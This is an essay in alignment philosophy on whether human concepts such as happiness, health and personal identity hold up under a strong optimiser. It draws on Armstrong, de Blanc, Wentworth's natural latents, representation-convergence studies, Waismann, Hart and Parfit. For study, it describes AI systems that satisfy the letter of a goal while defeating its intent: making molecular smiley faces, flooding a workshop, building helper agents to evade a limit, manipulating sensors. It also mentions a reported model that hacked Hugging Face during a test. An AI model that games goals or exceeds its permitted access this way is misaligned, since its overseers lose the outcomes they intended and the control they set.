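Armstrong illustrates the first premise with happiness. A happy person today usually smiles sincerely, says in surveys that she is happy, has chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine active in her brain, and feels that life is good. She also has features so universal that nobody thinks to list them, such as being a living creature and remaining the same person from day to day. Armstrong compares happiness to the *g factor*, a measure of intelligence that psychologists define by the correlation between people's abilities at different mental tasks.

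Some of these features already occur without the others. Someone with paralysed facial muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. Armstrong finds it harder to say whether "happy" fits people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, or a simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever. His instinct is that the word fits the people with amnesia but not the program, though he regards such decisions as judgement calls.

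The paralysed face is awkward for the premise, because people treat a smile as evidence of the feeling. Armstrong accepts this and says that if smiles stopped matching feelings, we should go with the feelings. The concept can therefore lose the smile from its bundle without harm, so the premise has to be about the feelings themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) argues in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* that the feelings are a bundle too. Scandinavian countries rank highest in surveys where people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries where people are asked about positive emotions, and African countries where they are asked how meaningful life is. Yet everybody agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

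In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated. He argues that the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal, so every gain in meaning brings an equal loss of positive emotion. That can't be true of everyone, since severe depression tends to destroy both. But if he is right about many lives, people already have to choose between parts of happiness. The word "happiness" would then depend less on a correlation between those parts than Alexander thinks, and people would have had some practice with the choices a strong optimiser would present.

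The exact definition of a word like "happiness" matters more when the word sets a goal, which Armstrong calls prescriptive use, than when it only describes something. A psychologist who decides that "true happiness" requires memory just needs another term for what amnesiacs feel. But if programmers have told an AI to increase happiness, the same decision removes amnesiacs from its goal, and the AI can sacrifice their happiness for anything it does value. Widening a prescriptive label is also risky, though Armstrong says less about that. If the printing program counts as happy, an AI could run a trillion copies of it on electricity that people need.

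### What holds the features together

The second premise is the easiest to accept. Our ancestors' taste for sweetness led them to ripe fruit, but confectioners later learned to supply sweetness without the fruit. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to think that values in general have a similar history. It argues that organisms tell good from bad using many separate mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. It also argues that intelligence relies on a prior selection of the aspects of a situation that were correlated with value in the past.

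Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia was a single communist state, he could usually serve Croatia, the party and the federation at the same time. When the country broke up in 1991, he had to choose between them even though nobody had set out to attack his values, and the strength of his feelings didn't determine which he should choose.

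Some correlations are much harder to break than others. An actor can smile without being happy, but separating someone's happiness from her memory takes a brain injury, and nobody today can move her memories into a new brain. People have already learned to apply the word "happy" without relying on the correlations that break easily. The argument therefore depends on an optimiser strong enough to break the ones they still rely on.

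### When the agent replaces its model of the world

Features that normally occur together can also stop doing so when an agent changes its model of the world, even if the world stays the same. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is an agent's account of what exists. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all, so its goal refers to things it no longer believes in.

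De Blanc thinks that an agent with a fixed ontology wouldn't be very powerful, so a strong optimiser would probably go through crises like this. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) relates the danger to AI researcher Nate Soares's worry that at some point an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations much more easily than its values. A better model of the world gives the AI more influence over the world, and if its goals keep their original definitions, things will go "hideously wrong".

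De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model. Let *U* be the utility function that scores each state in the old model, and let φ map each state in the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The agent scores a new state by the expected value of *U* under that distribution. To find φ, it also needs a map in the other direction, and it chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other. To test a pair, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of its sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the maps with the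 smallest total.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best maps his program found match each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, match the second and fourth new cells with the second and third old ones, and split the new middle cell about equally between those two old cells. The translated goal scores 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is surely what the programmers wanted.

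The method has more trouble with a slightly different goal. If the programmers had asked for the third of the four cells, the same maps would give a score of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent would stand in the fourth. That is correct if they wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. In the four-cell corridor they had in mind, both descriptions fit the same cell, so they never had to decide which they meant.

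De Blanc offers his method as a starting point, since it is ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also considers stating the goal entirely in terms of what the agent senses, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because a sensor reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate, so avoiding the ontological crisis this way would bring back proxy failure.

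### Searching where people don't look

People mostly imagine sensible ways to carry out an instruction. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, suggests that people generally search for options that are normal and good, and may never think of a terrible one that scores higher. In 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should try to keep getting better at compressing its sensory data, and expected this to lead it to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score higher by building boxes that encrypt long strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the keys, since each key would make a huge amount of data compressible at once.

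Current AI systems already use unusual means when given limited tasks. A commenter on Armstrong's *Value generalisation 2: the missing hole in AIs' abilities* (2026) mentions a model that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a test. But the incident is weak evidence about the hardest cases, because nobody had to rethink the concept of a test to see what had gone wrong.

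The third premise also depends on what people allow a system to do. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith describes safety as a matter of controlling an AI's options as well as its motivations. A system that can prescribe licensed drugs but can't build new lungs would seldom create a patient whom doctors didn't know how to classify, however widely it searched. So the premise is a prediction that somebody will build a strong optimiser and give it a wide range of options.

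### Why the highest scores lie at the edges

Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Edge instantiation* sets out his general hypothesis that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring option lies at an edge of the range of possibilities and looks weird to us. In the smile example, an AI that has an amount of matter *M* and uses *s* for each smile can make *M*/*s* smiles, so it does best by making *s* as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observes that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push any unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

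The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the wider class of cases *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way its programmers never intended. In his version of the smile example, an AI paralyses people's faces into permanent grins.

Alexander starts from a milder effect, which is that the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip, even though arm strength and grip strength are closely correlated. That person will still have a very good grip, so maximising arm strength would do little harm. Optimisation does much more harm when the features compete for the same resources, as smiles and people do for matter. Alexander doubts that his metaphor covers morality. Turning the whole universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria might be the best outcome for one moral theory and an abomination for another, even though both approve of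 giving to charity.

Yudkowsky's 2009 thesis that value is fragile is about incomplete goals. He argues that human values have several dimensions, and that losing just one could make the future worthless. A mind with all our values but no sense of boredom might spend eternity repeating a single experience. The argument presupposes that people can recognise a worthless future, so it gives no reason to think that the concept of a good life has broken down.

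An obvious objection to premise 4 is that many goals don't need an extreme world. Someone who asks for a full cauldron wants about four buckets of water, and more would be a nuisance. *Edge instantiation* follows this example through several attempts to limit the agent:

- Its makers reward it for the amount of water in the cauldron, and it floods the workshop.
- They forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, and it builds other agents to move the rest.
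- They give it a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, and it takes extreme precautions to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.
- They tell it to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop still qualifies, and some process inside the agent that minimises something else, such as its own use of disk space, may happen to prefer that plan.

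These examples are good reasons to distrust simple patches, but they assume an agent that maximises at some stage and gives no weight to anything else. A plumber could also be slightly more certain that a tank was full if he returned every hour with another bucket, but he doesn't, because he has other things to do and the owner would object. An agent that had several goals, or that preferred to use less effort, might also stop at four buckets. Whether a given trained system is more like the plumber or the agent in the workshop is an empirical question.

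### A wrong verdict or none

In most of these examples, people can easily see that the outcome meets the stated goal but not the intended one. A molecular smiley face is clearly not happy, and a flooded workshop is clearly not what the owner meant by a full cauldron. These are proxy failures, and they would disappear if the optimiser pursued the concept itself. This suggests another reply to the argument, that a capable system could represent the intended concept as easily as the proxy. A system that can design molecular smiley faces can surely also distinguish them from the happiness people asked for.

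Bostrom answers that the machine may well understand what its programmers meant but still pursue the goal they wrote. Armstrong likewise points out that it does no good for an AI to work out the values we would have wanted it to have if it follows different ones. Both answers are right about the danger, but they treat it as a problem of motivation. If the machine knows that a grin forced on a paralysed face isn't happiness, then the concept of happiness has not broken down under the machine's search.

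Even a system that has a concept needs a suitable description of a case to apply it correctly. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described this scene to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, but called the chicken a small pale fellow, held by the neck, who Diogenes argued was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human and recommended using a chicken instead. Armstrong concludes that choosing the relevant features is a skill in itself. A commenter objected that Diogenes's audience could see the bird, while the model had only a short description. The objection seems fair, because a person who read the same description would probably make the same mistake.

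Armstrong's claims of August 2026 go beyond proxy failure. He holds that human values are formally underdefined, meaning that no definition we can now write settles what they require in every possible future. According to *Value generalisation 2*, neither formal definitions nor training data are enough to determine these values in every environment, and observing the world can't supply what is missing. He also claims that an optimiser will move towards the situations where people have defined their values worst. Both claims support the conclusion, summarised in *Value generalisation theory of change*, that alignment probably can't be divided into simpler parts.

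*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* independently supports part of the first claim, arguing that values are too complex, and too largely implicit, for anyone to express as a mathematical utility function. But people may still have clear verdicts on particular cases, just as most native speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical even though they couldn't write down the grammar of their language. Showing that values are indeterminate, and not just hard to write down, requires cases where informed people have no settled view, such as the woman rebuilt from a preserved brain.

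Armstrong's second claim needs a further step, because a gap in people's values has no score and an optimiser has to assign one. Suppose that it scores a million possible lives from 0 to 100 by predicting how good people would judge them to be. For familiar lives, people's actual judgements keep the predictions roughly accurate. For lives on which nobody has a view, nothing corrects the predictions, so some may come out at 99 or 100 for no good reason. A system that picks the highest score will then tend to pick one of those lives. This tendency depends on how the system fills the gaps, however. If it gives a low score to any life on which people have no view, it will avoid such lives.

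Alexander describes how people could have such gaps without noticing. Two people learn the word "happy" from the same clear cases, but one comes to rely mainly on how people rate their lives and the other on how much positive emotion they feel. They might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and still disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans. If an AI can greatly increase either life ratings or positive emotion while reducing the other, a difference that neither person knew about could determine how everyone lives.

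Those two people disagree, but each reaches a verdict. Alexander finds a similar conflict within himself, since he wants to follow several moral principles at once, and a world that satisfies one perfectly while violating another seems repugnant to him. His reaction is also a verdict, against both extremes. If most people react as he does, moral concepts still give clear guidance about many extreme worlds, which is to avoid them.

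When people have no verdict on a case, nothing has necessarily gone wrong. The stroke patient with new brain tissue feels well and likes her life. If nothing settles whether the system has restored her to health, her family can't claim that it failed to. People can also often compare cases they can't decide. Armstrong says there may be no single best way for an AI to get human feedback in a strange situation, but that many ways would be terrible and some are clearly better than others. The same is probably true of treating the stroke patient, since her family would certainly prefer her present state to one in which she was frightened of them.

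The number of cases matters, though. A hospital with one such patient can see how she and her family feel after a year, and treat the next patient differently. If a system changed a billion people in the same week, it would do so before anyone had time to form a view, and the people it changed might no longer care about what they had lost.

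## The case that concepts follow structure in the world

A more hopeful view is that people have many of their everyday concepts because of how the world is structured, and that another mind that studied the same world would arrive at them too. These concepts would be like "gold", since an optimiser can't make a lump of gold with the chemistry of iron, even though it can separate a smile from happiness.

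The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that most physical systems have a short summary of everything relevant to predicting things far away from them. He also proposes that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily thought and language, and that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. A gear, for example, consists of a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting how the rest of the gearbox moves needs only the gear's angle of rotation. When balls bounce around in a sealed box, chaos soon makes their starting positions useless for prediction, while their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anything that needs to predict the box's behaviour would do well to track those three quantities.

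If Wentworth is right, human concepts aren't arbitrary, and a machine could learn them largely by studying the world. He presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer" that would find the natural summaries in any environment. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review that formalised several of his proofs, criticised his research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

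### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

The mathematics has advanced since then. A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature behind the movements of gas molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure of expressing its latent variables in terms of another agent's. They divide what the agents observe into parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and call a latent variable Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions:

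- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given Λ, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any small region of the container, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by observing those in a distant one. An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, uses a weaker form of redundancy for systems with many parts. It requires only that we can still recover the variable when any one part is missing.

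The main theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each one's latent variable satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short. The parts are independent given Bob's latent, so it must contain any information they share. If Alice's latent is natural, each part alone determines it, so her latent is shared information and Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since the parts are independent given either one. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each part alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

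The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's falls short of redundancy by ε₂ bits, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

This answers the worry that an alien mind might make all the predictions we make and share none of our concepts. But the theorem covers only the parts of the world where both minds make the same predictions, and a strong optimiser would presumably predict many things much better than people can. It also doesn't show that a natural latent exists for any given part of the world, or that a word like "health" refers to one.

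### A coin that nobody tosses any more

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. The tosses are independent given the bias, so mediation holds. The estimate of the bias is 0.600, and losing one toss changes it to 599/999 = 0.5996 or 600/999 = 0.6006. That change is tiny compared with the uncertainty of about 0.015 left after 1,000 tosses, so the bias also approximately meets the weaker redundancy condition. It doesn't meet the stronger one if each toss is a separate part, because one toss gives very little information about the bias. But if the parts are the first 500 tosses and the last 500, each half gives an estimate accurate to about 0.02.

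Wentworth and Lorell work out the error for two batches of 1,000 tosses, using a cruder summary that records only whether most of the tosses in a batch were heads. Someone who has seen one batch is uncertain about the other's summary by 0.058 bits on average, mainly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, the bias then determines the summary to within about 0.12 bits. By contrast, the exact proportion of heads is not a natural latent of the 1,000 tosses, because the tosses aren't independent given that proportion. Anyone who knows it and has seen 999 tosses can work out the last one.

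Suppose an agent stops tossing the coin and sets each result by hand. She chooses an unpredictable sequence of 500 faces, 60% of them heads, and then repeats it exactly. Either half still gives an estimate of 0.6, so redundancy holds. But mediation fails badly, because someone who knows the bias and has seen the first half can predict every face in the second. With real tosses, that person would still have had about 485 bits of uncertainty about the second half (500 × 0.971). If the agent instead picks each face separately, on a whim, the results may be independent again, but redundancy fails because they give no evidence about how the coin is weighted.

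The coin hasn't changed, and anyone who tossed it would still get heads about 60% of the time. But its bias no longer summarises the results, because they no longer come from tossing it.

If Alice and Bob both studied the agent's repeated sequence of 500 faces, the theorem would guarantee that they could translate this new concept between them, just as it did for the old one. The sequence is now an exact natural latent, since either half reveals it and nothing else remains to learn. So the theorem establishes that minds can agree about one world, but not that a concept keeps working when somebody changes the world. An AI and a family could share exactly the same concept of health and still be unable to say whether it applies to the stroke patient with new brain tissue.

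The theorem is more useful when an agent changes its model while the world stays the same, as in de Blanc's ontological crises. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts carry over into later theories. This works if the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world and the new theory's latents explain how those parts are related.

Wentworth accepts that natural abstractions depend on the state of the world. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, he gives the example of "tree-like DNA", which can be a natural abstraction when there are many similar trees. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree remained, much of that tree's DNA would no longer predict anything elsewhere, so it would no longer be a natural abstraction.

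### What holds a kind together

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about *natural kinds*, the groupings that science discovers in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, essentialists hold that each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all and only its members have. Having 79 protons is a plausible essence for gold. Species are more difficult, because their members vary and need not all share any one gene or trait. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds*, species and elements are the standard examples of natural kinds, but some philosophers deny that most of these examples qualify if a natural kind must have an essence.

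In the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that some kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. The members of such a kind tend to share a group of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. No single property is essential, so a tiger without orange fur is still a tiger. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) report in *Scientific kinds* that Boyd's theory is becoming the standard view in the philosophy of science, but they object that it neglects many of the kinds scientists use. Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC* that some natural kinds aren't clusters, that some clusters aren't natural kinds, and that Boyd's idea is better understood as an account of what underlies some kinds.

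Boyd wasn't writing about optimisers, but his account suggests when a concept should survive optimisation. If a mechanism produces certain features together, someone who sees some of them can infer the others wherever the mechanism operates, including in places nobody has visited. An optimiser can spoil this inference by disabling the mechanism, or by producing some of the features without it, for example by painting eggs blue. A concept of this kind should therefore survive where its mechanism still produces the features. It might survive elsewhere for some other reason, but the mechanism no longer gives us grounds to expect it to.

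The concept of gold clearly follows structure in the world. A neutral atom with 79 protons has 79 electrons, whose arrangement explains the metal's colour and its resistance to rust. Very fine particles of gold in water look red, but chemists still call them gold, because the same electrons explain the red. No search will find a way to keep the 79 protons and give the metal the chemistry of iron. Still, people who ask for gold usually want to be rich, and a machine that made huge amounts of it would ruin the price, so the instruction would fail even though the concept stayed well defined.

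The mechanism behind a species is easier to interfere with. Tigers resemble each other because they inherit genes from other tigers, learn to hunt from their mothers, and live in places where a tiger's body and habits are useful. A system told to preserve tigers could protect their forests and leave all this intact. It could also assemble a tiger genome from a database, grow the animal in an artificial womb and raise it in a warehouse. Most people would probably call that animal a tiger. They might be less sure after a hundred generations in which the system had chosen every gene, since only the system's choices would then keep the features together.

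Health depends on organs that rely on each other. A failing heart sends too little blood to the kidneys, and failing kidneys retain fluid that strains the heart. Pain and tiredness often warn of damage, so people who feel well usually are fairly well. These connections are why antibiotics could restore the pneumonia patient's lungs, mood and working life together. A system that replaced her organs with independent devices, or removed her wish to get out of bed, would bypass these connections. "Health" therefore passes the test for most of current medicine and fails it in roughly the cases that have already proved difficult.

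Single diseases fit this view better, and some philosophers of medicine treat them as clusters in Boyd's sense. In tuberculosis, for example, one bacterium causes the cough, the fever and the weight loss. An instruction to rid a patient of that bacterium would be clear even if her body had been heavily rebuilt, but it would not specify what else the system may do to her.

### Evidence from trained networks

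If natural abstractions exist, then AI systems that learn from different data should end up with similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell think this already happens to a large extent. They argue that babies must pick out the likely meanings of a new word before hearing it, because they learn the word from only a handful of examples. For AI systems, they cite the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

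Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. They then compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as language models improved. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a later measurement on the same set with one pair of models. The score was 0.135, or an average of 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance.

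Some of the other evidence for convergence was an artefact of size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that models using a longer list of numbers for each input can look more alike by chance. Models with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that the pairings were meaningless, measured how similar the models looked, and rescaled the real scores against that baseline. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between the language model's ability and similarity across the whole set of pictures from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not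 on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours in larger collections, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with 15 million items. In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car with the only other cars available, but in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed stable. They infer that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that agreement no longer rises much with recent, stronger language models.

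*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items in a set. The trees from more capable models linked more of the same pairs of items, which suggests that convergence isn't only local. The trend flattened when the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match.

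Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the links shared between trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local result. They also question the correction for size. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and similarity into −0.85, and they trace the drop to how the correction treats the best-matching layers. They consider global convergence an open question. They attribute at least part of the fall in large collections to ten neighbours covering a much smaller region, which is close to what Koepke and colleagues say themselves.

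These results are encouraging for concepts like "car" and "dog", but less so for the cases that matter for strong optimisation, which tend to depend on fine distinctions. A machine would easily recognise the stroke patient as a person who can walk and talk, but it would also have to judge whether she had been restored to health. In a simplified model, Shi and colleagues prove that two networks with different training objectives can order all distances the same way but differ in the relative sizes of those distances. Two such networks could rank patients identically from sickest to healthiest but draw the line between sick and healthy in different places.

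The networks might also agree because they learned from photographs and text that people made, and so picked up a human way of dividing the world rather than the world's own structure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes the inference from similar representations to a single underlying reality, and warns that some of the similarity may be spurious. None of these experiments changed the world to test whether the networks would still agree, or whether their shared categories would still be useful.

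### Concepts that carry values

The most serious objection is that concepts such as justice and flourishing may have no structure in the world to follow. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* argues that another mind could recover a human concept from the world only if the concept depends mainly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree plausibly does. But the human concept of justice probably also depends on social instincts, which are complicated and could have evolved differently. A machine that knew everything about courts and contracts might therefore still be unable to recover our concept of justice from them.

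Another commenter points out that even people with nearly identical brains form different concepts. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators kept track of a voyage by imagining how a third island moved against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, even though sometimes no such island existed. The example also shows that people can learn unfamiliar concepts, since anthropologists did eventually understand the method. But they could ask the navigators and watch them sail, whereas nobody can consult people who have already settled what "flourishing" means in a rebuilt world.

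Wentworth has two replies. The first, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes natural abstractions as the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. A machine could share our concept of a person without sharing our view of how a person should live. This reply is plausible, but it means the hypothesis doesn't cover "flourishing" unless someone shows that flourishing is also an input.

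His other reply is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. Different people may use different ones, and someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it. But two people who have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it, so pointing roughly at a natural abstraction is enough to pick it out. This would help with Alexander's example of two people who learn the word "happy" from the same cases and come to mean different things by it. If the candidate meanings are distinct, such as satisfaction with life and positive emotion, a machine could list them and ask which was meant. Somebody would still have to choose, because the structure of the world wouldn't determine which one to use.

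The philosopher Ian Hacking raised a similar doubt in *On Boyd* (1991), where he welcomed Boyd's theory of clusters but resisted extending natural kinds to kinds of people. Boyd (1991) replied by defending a broader use of the idea. He had introduced clusters as part of a theory of ethics. He proposed that human goods such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life tend to support each other, and that moral goodness consists of this cluster together with the psychological and social mechanisms that sustain it.

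If Boyd is right, flourishing has a mechanism, and people on opposite sides of the world could discover the same one. But that mechanism consists of human needs and institutions, which a strong optimiser could change much more easily than the number of protons in gold. People now need friends partly because they need help and company, and keeping friends teaches them to cooperate. A machine that supplied everyone with perfect help and company could leave them happier and more in control of their lives, but with no friends. Boyd's account doesn't tell us whether such people would be flourishing, though it does explain why we have rarely had to decide.

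## The case that concepts are extended by decision

People can decide whether a word applies when the structure of the world doesn't settle it. Several philosophers think that people often extend words to new cases this way. On their view, people's past use of a word determines how it applies to the cases they had in mind and to very similar ones, but leaves the rest open. Someone who later applies the word to an unforeseen case is making a choice, even if she feels that she is recognising a fact.

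### Waismann's cat

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann put forward this idea in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his main example. A man says that there is a cat next door and goes to check. He strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or it dies and somebody revives it, which is impossible with ordinary cats. Waismann asks whether the man should say that he has found a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties.

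The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle this, because they never needed an answer. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a word has open texture if there could be something that it neither definitely covers nor definitely excludes, even given everything people have said and done with the word and all the other facts. A complete study of the animal's anatomy therefore wouldn't help. In *Open Texture*, Margalit summarises Waismann's reason, which is that no set of rules can determine how a word applies in every possible situation because we can't envisage them all.

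Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a more exact rule can remedy. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest that we could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. But a word can be clear in every actual case and still have open texture. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother", which caused little trouble while the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the foetus and raised the child. Once three different women could do these things, it became pointless to ask which was the real mother. A more careful definition in 1900 would hardly have prevented this, because its author wouldn't have known which assumption would fail.

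Shapiro and Roberts say that when a new case arrives, speakers can decide that the word covers it or that it doesn't, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture remains whatever they choose, since there will be unforeseen cases of gestational motherhood too.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and his cat example does seem to mix them. The man can't be certain he has seen a cat, because the animal may yet do something strange. This would be true even if "cat" had a sharp boundary. Whether the word covers a giant cat is a separate question, and an optimiser that knew everything about the animal would still face it.

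### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In 1958 he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that better drafting wouldn't remove such doubts, because legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances and so their aims are indefinite too. When they banned vehicles, they were thinking of cars and buses and wanted a peaceful park. They hadn't considered whether to give up some of that peace so that children could drive electric toy cars. When the first toy car arrives, somebody has to choose between the peace and the children's fun, and that choice makes the legislators' aim more definite.

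The stroke patient's family is in much the same position as Hart's legislators. The family wanted her to be well, but they had never compared a fluent, cheerful woman who has lost interest in her husband with one who still loves him but can't speak.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart that people interpret rules by their purpose. If veterans wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it would be odd to forbid it on the grounds that a truck is a vehicle. Fuller's point leaves fewer cases to decide afresh, since a known purpose can settle a case where following the words alone would give the wrong answer. It doesn't help with the toy car, though, because the rule's purpose is unsettled there.

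Unlike the family, a judge has the authority to settle a dispute, and the legislature can change the rule if it dislikes the result. A strong optimiser would need many decisions that nobody would have the job of making.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same issue about persons. In a 1972 review of a collection of essays on identity, he complained about philosophers who used science fiction to find out what being the same person logically requires. He wrote that asking this about unprecedented circumstances suggests that words have more logical force than our past needs gave them. For example, people have needed to establish whether a defendant is the person who robbed a bank, but have never had to decide whether to imprison a copy of the robber.

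### Parfit's teletransporter

Derek Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, imagines travelling to Mars by machine. He presses a green button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the information to Mars by radio. A second machine there builds an exact copy out of new matter. About an hour after he presses the button, someone wakes up on Mars who seems to remember pressing it.

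Parfit writes in *The unimportance of identity* that some people regard teletransportation to Mars as merely the fastest way to travel, while others think that the traveller makes a terrible mistake and that only a replica wakes up. Both sides agree that the person on Mars is exactly like the traveller, as two white billiard balls can be exactly alike. They disagree about whether he is *numerically* identical to the traveller, meaning one and the same person.

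In a variation that Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the original alive, but he will soon die. He and his replica exist at the same time, so Parfit (1987) finds it fairly clear that the replica isn't him and that he is about to die. Parfit chose other cases to be much less clear. The most important is the *combined spectrum*, from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is a long series of possible operations, each of which replaces more of someone's cells than the last, using a plan of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30. The series runs from replacing nothing to destroying the patient's body and building a perfect replica of Garbo. In between, the person who wakes up resembles the patient less and Garbo more, in both body and mind.

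The argument runs as follows:

1. The patient survives at the near end of the series and doesn't survive at the far end.
2. If there is always a yes-or-no answer, then somewhere in the series the patient survives one operation but would have died if the surgeons had replaced a few more cells.
3. It is hard to believe that the difference between life and death could depend on those few cells, and no test could ever show where the line was.
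4. So in the middle of the series there is no answer to the question "Will that person be me?"

The patient could still know exactly which cells the surgeons will replace and which memories the person who wakes will have. Parfit therefore calls the question of whether that person is the patient *empty*. The blogger dynomight, summarising *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates this with a club that stops meeting and later starts again. We can know who joined, when they met and what rules they followed, and still ask whether it is the same club. Anyone who answers is deciding what to count as the same club, because there is nothing left to find out.

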